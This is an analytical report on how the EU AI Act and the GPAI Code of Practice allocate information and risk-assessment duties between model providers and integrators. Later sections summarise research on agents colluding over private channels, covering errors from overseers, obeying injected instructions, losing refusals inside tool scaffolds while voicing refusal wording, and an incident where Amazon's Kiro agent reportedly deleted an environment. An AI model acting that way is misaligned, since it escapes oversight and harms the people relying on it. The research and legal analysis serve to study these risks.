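Adding AI models to paragraph 4 resolves only a minor doubt about whether it covered them. Schnurr already counted models as components under the older wording, and the open-source exemption already excluded general-purpose models. The change to paragraph 2 is more substantial, because a supplier could easily meet a general requirement to provide necessary information with a brochure, but not a duty to report failure modes.

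Oddly, it also lets an employer that turns an office assistant into a screening tool demand the assistant's known failure modes, unless the seller has ruled out such use. The integrator, which planned a high-risk product from the start, has no express right to know the failure modes of the models it buys, because Annex XII doesn't list them and paragraph 4 leaves the details to the agreement. A model provider could argue that the legislature knew in 2026 how to require disclosure of failure modes and chose to leave Article 53 unchanged. But the omission may equally be an oversight, and Article 53(1)(b) is broad enough to cover failure modes anyway.

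Article 25 also protects trade secrets unevenly. In the European Commission's current text, paragraph 5 protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 only determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and does not require anyone to share information. The drafters may have meant paragraph 4. Suppliers under paragraph 4 must currently rely on recital 88 and general trade secrets law to protect their secrets.

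### What the integrator can ask of each supplier

The integrator has the strongest claim against the provider of the large model. It can already demand the Annex XII documentation if that model came onto the market after 2 August 2025, and otherwise from August 2027. It can also ask specific questions, such as whether the provider tested for different treatment of men and women with the same employment history, how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and which conditions reduce its accuracy. If the provider has signed the Code, the 14-day limit applies to questions whose answers the integrator needs to understand the model or to comply with the Act.

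From December 2027 the two companies will also need a written agreement. Schnurr proposes what it might cover. For Article 9, the supplier would describe the risks it has identified, its countermeasures and the scope of its tests. For Article 10, it would report on data quality checks and bias assessments. For Article 15, it would supply average performance, how performance varies across contexts, known triggers of failure, vulnerabilities and patches. These items nearly match the right-hand column of the first table, which suggests that a well-drafted agreement could fill most of the gaps in Annex XII.

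Schnurr would also limit what the integrator may ask. Each request would have to serve a specific duty under the Act, and the integrator could ask for more information about inputs that affect the system's risks more. The large model ranks the applicants, so the integrator could ask a great deal about it but could not expect the provider's findings on biological weapons, which have no bearing on recruitment. The limit is sensible because a supplier with many customers could otherwise spend its time on speculative questions while urgent ones wait.

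The agreement should also cover logs. Article 12 requires the hiring agent to record events automatically, but Schnurr points out that a provider typically cannot see the logs of a component it reaches over the internet. If the large model runs on its developer's servers, the integrator can record what it sent and what came back, but would need the developer's help to find out whether, for example, a safety filter altered a reply.

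The smaller model's developer owes no Annex XII documentation, but Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement, and that requirement binds the integrator as well. Read literally, the article bars the integrator from using a downloaded model in a high-risk product without such an agreement. The integrator could argue that the licence is a written agreement, but open licences seldom promise assistance. On Schnurr's narrower reading, the integrator could use the model without an agreement but would have to find its weaknesses without the developer's help.

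The integrator needs much simpler facts from the supplier of a paid connector, such as how the connector reports errors, which permissions it can restrict and when updates will come. Open-source connectors are exempt.

Many integrators obtain models through a cloud service that hosts several developers' models, so their only contract is with the cloud company. Article 53 still obliges the model provider to make its documentation available to these integrators. Schnurr compares two arrangements for sharing the further information under Article 25. In the first, each supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk system, which fits the wording of Article 25(4) but fails when the companies don't know of each other. In the second, which Schnurr prefers, each company passes the information to the next one in the chain under the contract between them.

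The second arrangement is more workable, but paragraph 4 mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers, so it gives a cloud company no clear right to demand information from the model developer on the integrator's behalf. Schnurr accepts that this would need guidance. Each company in the chain may also shorten or misunderstand what it passes on. A warning that the model is unreliable on two-column CVs could reach the integrator as a general remark about document formats.

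### What companies disclose in practice

Nobody has yet published a count of what model providers give their customers privately under Article 53, so the best available figures concern public disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

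The average score fell from 58 partly because the researchers changed the indicators, which made the test stricter, and added companies. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many evaluations, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so an integrator can't tell whether a model with a high score on a reading test reads well or had already seen the answers.

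Signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code improved transparency, because companies that already publish more may be more willing to sign, and the duties on model providers had only just begun. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee good public documentation, although the exemption in Article 53(2) partly relies on openness as a substitute for required documents.

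Information about finished agents is also scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used only public material and correspondence with the developers, and did not test the agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

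These figures matter most for the amended Article 25(2). An employer that adapts one of these agents to recruitment will need to know its limitations and failure modes, but most of the agents have no published agent-specific evaluation. The seller may have unpublished results that it would have to share. But it may have none, and a duty to report known failure modes achieves little if the seller hasn't looked for any. Staufer and colleagues excluded agents built for a single field, so a specialised hiring product might be better documented.

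*From Release to Adoption* (2025) classifies 115 problems with information and documentation that developers had when reusing pre-trained models. Sixty-one were requests for guidance, such as how to use a function with the developer's own model. Another 26 concerned missing, outdated or inaccurate documentation, and 18 concerned further resources such as original training settings and scripts. Many of these are practical questions that Annex XII's item on technical means should answer. But most of these developers presumably had no legal duty to assess risks, and providers of high-risk systems will ask different questions once they have one.

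Integrators also need sound methods for checking the combined system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and fit their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified. Of those, 65.5% proposed or outlined an audit without applying an existing method. Seven concerned hiring, and 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Limited access to information and technical evidence was one of the main constraints on the audits.

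This review compares AI integration with aviation, where aircraft makers have used integration audits since the 1960s. Those audits involve independent auditors, a traceable procedure and tests for faults in the system as a whole. Integrators of AI models have no comparable routine. The review probably understates what is available now, because its searches date from November 2024, before most current agents existed, and it excluded formal technical standards.

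Articles 53 and 25 set rules for how information should travel down the supply chain, although Davis and colleagues also suggest that there are none. But they are right that lack of notice is a problem. They describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was an online form. A European integrator could negotiate a notice period, but Annex XII does not entitle it to one.

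### Guidance and model contracts

The Commission could resolve several of these uncertainties without new legislation. In November 2025 it announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, and it was still preparing them in May 2026. Schnurr reported in June that system providers were already asking their suppliers what they could expect.

Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, free of charge. In June, Schnurr still treated these terms as something the Office might develop. They would most help small integrators, who could cite an official text when negotiating with a large supplier. The amendment added AI models to the first part of paragraph 4 but not to the part on contract terms, which still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. The AI Office can reasonably treat a model as a component, as Schnurr did under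 the old wording.

Good terms would distinguish between information that the supplier must send unprompted and information that it gives on request. Schnurr recommends that suppliers report updates and newly discovered risks unprompted, because an integrator can't ask about a change it doesn't know of. Schnurr also suggests that a trusted third party could check very sensitive material, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, and report only the conclusion to the integrator. Suppliers could also send such material directly to the authorities, but Article 25(4) provides no clear basis for that, since it frames the duty as owed to the high-risk provider.

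### What would settle the dispute

The legal half of the dispute is fairly easy to settle. Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annex XII by delegated act in light of technological developments, so it could add evaluation results, known failure modes and notice of significant changes. Alternatively, the AI Office could declare that the existing duty to enable understanding and compliance already covers these items, and enforce it. A model provider that disagreed could challenge this in court.

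Existing studies don't show whether integrators actually need the missing items. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) has a useful design for answering part of this question. It asks developers who publish models on Hugging Face how complete their documentation is and what hinders release, and asks developers who reuse such models in their own software how they cope when documentation is missing. A similar survey of high-risk providers and their suppliers could record each request for information, how long the answer took, and any refusal on grounds of trade secrecy.

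An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give two groups of integrators the same two models, which have faults their providers already know about. One group would receive only the Annex XII documents, and the other would also receive evaluation results and failure modes. Both would then test a hiring agent before a simulated sale. If the first group found nearly as many faults as the second, Teichmann would be largely right and the short list would do little harm. If it missed faults the providers knew about, the Commission would have good reason to lengthen the list before December 2027.

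## Whether model providers must assess combinations of models and tools

A model provider can warn integrators only about faults it has found, and some faults appear only when a model works with tools or other models. Article 55 doesn't mention such combinations. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's use. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to do this.

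The official text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The chapter's binding sentences begin "Signatories will". Lists of examples follow many of these sentences, and signatories may choose from them or use other methods.

| Step | What a signatory must do | What the chapter leaves open |
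|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measures 2.1 and 2.2) | Include four specified risks, look for others, and write scenarios for each | The number of scenarios and their detail |
| Test the model (Measure 3.2) | Use state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests | The method, such as question sets, simulations or adversarial testing |
| Model and estimate risks (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | Work out how each risk could materialise, how likely it is and how severe | Whether to express the estimate in numbers or in words |
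| Monitor after release (Measure 3.5) | Gather information on the model's capabilities, behaviour or effects | The method, such as user feedback or watching software repositories |
| Reduce risks (Measure 5.1) | Put appropriate safeguards in place that withstand attack | The safeguards, such as filters or identifiers for agents |

A recital at the start of the chapter says that the chapter is relevant only for providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". But the same recital recognises that a provider's assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and "other software into which the model may be integrated", because these can change what the model does and how well its safeguards work. A recital guides interpretation but doesn't create a duty, so any duty to examine combinations has to come from the measures and appendices.

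### The four specified risks and the open list

Every signatory must consider four risks, regardless of what other risks it identifies. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

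None of the Code's specified risks is defined by the number of AI systems involved, and a combination of systems can bring about any of them. Suppose a large model plans an intrusion into a hospital network, has a specialised model write the code and runs the result through a network scanner. The large model's provider can't exclude this scenario from its risk assessment just because the attack needs three components. Cyber offence is a specified risk, and the Code's description of it includes operational use and the scaling of attacks.

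A signatory must also compile its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, discrimination and threats to economic security. Industry-wide price rises caused by trading agents could therefore enter the list, but they stay on it only if they also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a much harder test.

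### Tools, collusion and human oversight

To decide which risks are systemic, a signatory considers their sources. Appendix 1.3, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists possible sources in three groups. Several entries describe combined systems almost exactly.

| Group | Entries that concern combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning; using tools | The large model searches the applicant database by itself |
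| Propensities (what a model tends to do) | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems; mis-coordination or conflict with them | A purchasing agent and a sales agent drive up a price |
| Affordances (what a model's set-up lets it do) and context | Access to tools, including other AI models or systems; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI | The large model relies on the smaller model's reading of a CV |

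The CV reader in the hiring agent therefore counts as a tool that the large model uses. If access to this smaller model contributes to a systemic risk, the large model's provider cannot disregard it on the grounds that it is someone else's product.

It is less clear how firmly the list binds a signatory. The appendix describes its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential" sources, so a provider may conclude that one of them does not contribute to a risk. But Measure 2.1 requires the provider to analyse the relevant characteristics of each risk, such as its sources, on the basis of this appendix. Under the glossary, "including", in all its grammatical forms, introduces the minimum content of a term, and each of the three groups begins with "include". A signatory would have trouble defending an analysis that never considered collusion or interaction, but it doesn't have to run a separate test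 for each entry.

The glossary also defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with others, so a source is not yet a risk. If two agents at one employer conceal an error from a recruiter, they have colluded, but the harm is local and is the integrator's concern. If the large model generally covers up for other AI systems, that tendency could help many agents escape supervision, and the model's provider should examine it under loss of control.

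The list also includes discriminatory bias, which slightly strengthens the case for treating the large model's bias against employment gaps as a systemic risk.

### Testing with tools and scaffolding

Appendix 3.2 contains the clearest duty on combinations. It requires signatories to "match the expected use context" of the model when they test it, for example with equivalent tools or scaffolding. Scaffolding is the program around a model that gives it instructions, stores its intermediate results and lets it act repeatedly. The expected context depends on integrations planned or considered for the model, and on those already in use for similar models if the provider knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

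Companies already connect models to databases, so the large model's provider should expect this use. Testing the model's hacking skills only in a chat window would probably breach the appendix. The provider should give the model a database tool and see whether, for instance, it tries to get round a read-only restriction. The provider doesn't need to use the same connector that the integrator bought, and may not know that the integrator exists.

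The glossary also treats versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, so the provider cannot argue that its product is only the bare model. The assessment generally covers all versions that together create the risk, including those in wide use.

The appendix also requires testers to be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If the scenario involves criminals who link several models, a test of one model alone will underestimate what they can do. Open-ended tests under Measure 3.2 must look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Gardhouse and colleagues read this as including tests of how a model behaves as part of an agent that pursues a goal over time.

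All these tests measure what the provider's own model can do, or tends to do, in realistic surroundings. They don't establish whether a finished product is safe. For instance, a cyberattack test with a generic database would not reveal that the large model treats the smaller model's blank fields as "no degree".

No provider could test every product. With 20 common tools, an integrator can choose three in 1,140 ways, and adding one of five smaller models gives 5,700 combinations. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testing every combination in 20 days would mean testing 285 a day. Automated tests could cover some of them, but someone would have to decide what counts as a failure in each. The Code therefore relies on samples. Test results must be valid outside the laboratory, and a provider may show this by documenting how its test environments vary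 and how they differ from real use.

### Risk modelling, release and monitoring

After testing, the provider works out the pathways by which each systemic risk might occur. Measure 3.3 requires this analysis to build on the provider's scenarios and the information it has gathered. A pathway through several agents isn't expressly required, but a provider that knew of a plausible one and left it out would be ignoring its own findings.

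The process for deciding on release handles combinations less well. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add other measures. Two models that each stay below a tier could exceed it together, but the provider would notice only if its testers had given one model access to the other. The provider must also add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for later changes. This margin could allow for untested combinations, but the Code does not set its size. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

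A model provider's monitoring duties after release depend on who sells the product. Under Measure 3.5, a model provider with its own agent on the market must monitor the model as part of that agent. It must also do "appropriate" monitoring for other companies' products, but the Code lists only possible methods, such as collecting user feedback or analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. The large model's provider must therefore monitor the model inside its own office assistant, but may choose a less direct method for the integrator's hiring agent.

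The provider must also describe how its model fits into AI systems and how the software components feed into one another, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", so a provider that doesn't ask may have less to describe. Other measures partly correct for this, because the provider has to gather market information and may have to reassess the model when its use changes. The Model Report is the document in which a signatory justifies a release to the AI Office, and the Code's examples of reasons to update it include material changes in integration and access to additional tools. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that such a change has materially undermined its justification.

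Measure 5.1 of the Code lists eight examples of safeguards, including "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifiers, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These techniques would help with the trading agents, which could at least recognise each other as machines. But a signatory may omit them if its other safeguards are appropriate.

### Combinations outside the chapter

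Many harmful combinations fall outside the chapter because their risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code, following the Act, treats that specificity as an "essential" characteristic of systemic risk. Wide reach and the ability to set off chain reactions are only "contributing" characteristics. If twenty hiring agents built on one model all mark down the same unusual qualification, the combined effect has a wide reach, but a much weaker model might mark it down too.

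The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter stress the same condition. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, they say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They want the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were worried mainly about the computing threshold, which by some estimates will soon cover hundreds of models, but their proposal would also exclude most everyday failures of combined systems.

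The chapter does not cover models below the systemic-risk class. The provider of the large model may have to consider what that model can do when combined with the smaller one, but the smaller model's developer has no matching duty. If an integrator combined two models below that class into something dangerous, Article 55 would not require either developer to assess the combination. The Commission could designate one of them as a systemic-risk model, but probably only after somebody had noticed the problem.

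An exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models narrows the testing further. A provider may compare a new model with one it has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and meets some other conditions, it needs no independent external evaluation for the risk being assessed. The conditions refer to known differences in capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but not expressly to differences in tools. A slightly weaker model sold with many more connectors might therefore qualify, unless the provider could reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario, which new connectors may well create.

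A provider that doesn't sign the voluntary Code isn't bound by the wording of Appendix 3.2, but Article 55 still requires it to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art tools and assess risks that arise from use. It would need a good reason for testing without the tools its customers use. Signing doesn't fully protect a provider either, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

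### Two readings of foreseeable integration

On a broad reading, foreseeable integration includes common agent set-ups, and the provider must examine how its model behaves in them, including when it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission leans toward this reading in its preliminary answer on agents, which cites the Code's passages on tools, human oversight, interactions and testing in the expected context. It also cites the passage on safe ecosystems of agents, though the Code offers such ecosystems only as an example.

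A practical argument for this reading is that some risks are easier to deal with once, in the model, than separately in every product. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point, using the example of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data. The same reasoning applies if the large model tends to obey instructions from any other agent that contacts it. Its provider could find and reduce that tendency for all customers. Otherwise, each integrator would have to discover it alone.

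A provider could argue for a narrower reading, in which its duty does not cover risks from interaction. The chapter excludes AI systems, and its list contains only potential sources of risk. The integrator chose the combination and can test it. When agents from two companies interact, the model provider may have no access to the other agent and no contract with its owner. The provider could add that the drafters wanted to limit the duties to frontier models.

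The narrow reading is too restrictive as a general rule. It leaves the entries on collusion and interaction with little meaning, and it conflicts with the mandatory duty to match the expected use context. A provider that can't test one particular partner can still test typical ones. Under the Code, signatories must also interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which counts against a reading that doesn't account for how people now use models.

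The broad reading goes too far if it makes the provider assess every harm that a common agent might cause, because a harm can arise in a foreseeable set-up without being systemic. The best interpretation is probably that the provider must test its model in common set-ups, with tools and where relevant with other AI models, but only for systemic risks. For example, it would have to check whether the large model escapes from a database it should only query, but not whether the purchasing agent pays the right invoice.

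Suppose thousands of purchasing and sales agents use the same large model and push up food prices across Europe. The set-up is foreseeable, and the effect on the Union market would be significant. Whether the provider had to look for this risk depends on how "specific" is read. A strict reading excludes the risk if weaker models would have caused the same price rise, however great the damage. A looser reading would include it if greater capability made the rise faster or harder to detect.

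### What signatories and the AI Office have shown

Companies' published frameworks are only limited evidence of which reading they follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 2.1. It uses Anthropic's framework from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Both predate the final Code, so they can't show how either company interprets it.

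On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a newer framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the Code. It covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which correspond to the four specified risks. These categories fit either reading, because a company assessing loss of control can test for collusion between agents or test one model at a time.

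The details that would distinguish the two readings belong in the Model Reports, where a signatory must explain its assumptions about how others will integrate the model, describe its tests and supply sample results. The AI Office receives the full reports, except for anything that national security law requires a company to remove. The public receives at most a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results. An integrator may therefore be unable to find out whether the provider ever tested the large model with another AI system, even though the AI Office can.

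Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler also reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

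Signatories and the AI Office also have a forum for agreeing on a common reading. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that they met on 17 July to discuss how to implement measures in the Safety and Security chapter, among others.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study released on 28 October, examines who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk under Commitment 8. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers recommendations and a checklist. The study covers only responsibility within one company, so it doesn't resolve how far that company must assess other companies' tools.

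### Guidance and a test of "specific"

A similar study of Commitments 2 and 3, on identifying and analysing risks, would be more useful for combined systems. It could specify when a provider "knows" of an integration, how many typical set-ups make a fair sample and when a test needs a second AI model. The Code requires signatories to interpret the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office, so official answers would influence how they interpret it without a change in the law. The chairs also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A review could require the safeguards for agent ecosystems, which are now only an example.

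The AI Office could publish totals from the Model Reports to show current practice without revealing trade secrets. It could state how many signatories tested their models with tools, how many added another AI model, and how many used one from a different developer. If nearly all of them already tested typical combinations, the narrow reading would matter little in practice. If almost none did, the Office would have to decide whether to enforce Appendix 3.2 or accept less thorough testing.

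To help settle the dispute over "specific", researchers could simulate a market with 50 purchasing agents and 50 sales agents, all running on a systemic-risk model, and then repeat the trial with a much weaker model and the same tools, instructions and stock levels. If prices rose just as far with the weaker model, the provider could fairly argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If prices spiralled only with the stronger model, the provider would find it very hard to leave the risk out of its assessment. If the models differed only in how fast or how far prices rose, the AI Office or a court would have to decide how much of a difference "specific" requires.

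## What experiments and incidents show about combined systems

A simulated market would test one suspected interaction between agents, but researchers have already run similar experiments on other combinations. These experiments help test whether, as critics of the AI Act assume, models and tools can fail together in ways that tests of each part would miss. Incidents outside the laboratory provide more evidence, but it is harder to interpret.

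*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together if the goal requires a capability from each. Suppose one agent can read salary records but can't send messages outside the company, while another can send messages but can't read the records. A tester who examined either agent alone would find no way for the salaries to leak. The proof doesn't show how often real products contain such pairs, or whether real agents would do what the combination makes possible.

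### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures between agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops and errors that spread through a network of agents. It criticises developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

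The taxonomy covers only interactions between agents, so none of its three kinds includes a single model that becomes less safe once a company connects it to tools. The hiring agent could fail in this way.

*SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, also warns that a failure among several agents may have nothing to do with their interaction. If one agent working alone would have made the same mistake, the number of agents is irrelevant. The most useful experiments therefore compare the combined system with a single agent or an unconnected model.

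### Coding agents that succeed alone and fail together

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They built 155 pairs of programming tasks in which two developers each ask their own agent to change the same software. Each agent normally sees only its own developer's request. In 85 pairs, called "contradictory", both changes affect the same piece of code, but there is a solution that satisfies both developers. In the other 70, called "complementary", the two changes must fit together, for example because one part of the program supplies data to the other.

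The researchers gave both requests to a single agent and compared its results with those of two agents arranged in various ways. The table shows how often agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, for 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
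| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six further set-ups with open-weight models produced the same pattern. Replacing the single agent with two unaware agents lowered the average success rate from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

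Lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. When the single agent could check its work against the benchmark's own tests, it solved 98% of the contradictory pairs. Two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own half, solved 38%. In 58% of the parallel arrangements' failures on these pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no way of combining the halves passed the joint tests. These results strongly support the premise.

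Still, many of these failures would be easy to notice. In 98% of the cases where both halves worked alone, the standard software for merging code reported a conflict. The complementary pairs are more worrying, because in 53% of their failures the code merged without warning. In those cases, the halves used different names or data formats, so they didn't work together. The hiring agent would have the same kind of fault if its smaller model left a field blank for an unknown university and its larger model read the blank as "no degree".

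Letting the agents talk helped little. They usually discussed the right piece of code, but about a third of their messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% of messages before making their first change. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other.

Most of this is miscoordination, since a joint solution always existed. The behavior of agents working in turn looks more like conflict. On contradictory pairs, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs. The first developer's request then passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when no overwriting occurred. Showing agents the history of earlier changes made overwriting more common, partly because they often mistook the other agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task. Both patterns arose mainly from the interaction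 between parties.

The benchmark can't show how common these clashes are. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination and discarded contradictory pairs that a simple merge would have solved, so the design partly explains the size of the drop. They also tested only pairs of agents, and only on programming.

*CooperBench* (2026) had already found a similar gap in January, using agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two cooperating agents succeeded on 25% of its tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent building both features. The gap persists with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, so more capable models have evidently not removed the problem.

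### Private channels and false claims

Collusion is harder to measure, because agents may agree to something improper and not do it, or do it without discussing it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues therefore examined both messages and actions in *Colosseum* (2026). They instructed teams of agents to achieve the best result for the whole team on tasks such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients. They then gave two members a private channel and compared the outcome with that of a team that had only a public channel.

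Without being told to collude, the pair gained some advantage over its teammates in 11 of the 19 models tested. An AI judge found a clear increase in collusive language in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models showed an advantage and 15 showed collusive language.

The result for uninstructed agents is weak. The figure of 11 counts any advantage above zero, and even if the channel had no effect, chance would produce a small advantage in about half the models. In an example that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work, which many managers would consider good teamwork. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. The experiment shows more convincingly that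 most models will collude when told to, which matters if a dishonest company gives the instruction.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested how a false claim spreads. In a group scheduling meetings, several agents repeatedly said that one colleague was unavailable. As more agents repeated the claim, belief in it generally rose in proportion, though the quality of the schedule suffered less. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the tasks were short, so the result may not carry over to a group that runs on different models and works for weeks.

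The cause again lay in the interaction, since an agent's only fault was believing the claim. *SoK* describes attacks that spread in a similar way, with an outsider's hostile instructions passing through several honest agents until they reach one with access to a sensitive tool. It also cites research in which truthful reports steered a group of agents towards a false belief, so checking each message for accuracy isn't always enough.

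*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that technical measures such as common communication standards can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion arise from agents' incentives and will persist despite safety training. The experiments only partly support this distinction. A communication channel did little to help the coding agents. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, auditing the private channel and verifying claims both significantly reduced collusion and its effects. However, those measures worked by supervising the agents from outside, which fits the argument that training alone won't be enough.

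### The same model with and without tools

A model can also behave differently after a company builds it into an agent, even without a second agent. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first directly and then through five programs that turn the same model into a scientific agent by adding instructions, tools and repeated calls.

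On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts for 2% of the requests. That figure rose to 72% inside a program called DrugAgent, and to 20% and 24% inside two others. It stayed at 2% inside a program called STELLA. None of the requests included an attempt to trick the model.

The newest model tested, GPT-6-Luna, complied with direct harmful requests no more often inside any of the programs than it did alone. Under an adaptive attack, however, its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% inside the programs. GPT-5.5's rate under the same attack rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 alone in 56% of cases, and one of the programs lowered that rate by 20 percentage points.

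A safety test of the model alone would therefore have predicted the finished agent's behavior poorly, and would sometimes have overstated the risk. The change came from how the agent was assembled, though one could also blame the model because its refusals depend so heavily on their setting. The figures are limited because an AI model judged the answers, no chemists checked whether they were correct, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once. The researchers also don't know which part of each program caused the change.

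*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) narrows down the possible causes by keeping the model and the harmful requests the same. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot, but only 3% when its input also described an agent's role and the available tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models committed no violations in a text-only setting but did so in as many as 85% of cases once they had tools. Some responses included the wording of a refusal along with the forbidden action. An employer that read only the hiring agent's messages could miss such an action.

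Models that process images show the same weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, models more often failed to refuse when they used tools. It suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request just before the final answer partly restored the refusals, so the company that assembles an agent may be able to reduce the problem without retraining the model.

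A combination can also be safer than its parts. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for better arrangements of several agents and improved measured safety by 79.4%.

### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption that the Financial Times later attributed to Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder reports that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter.

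Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event was extremely limited, affecting only one of 39 regions and only a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

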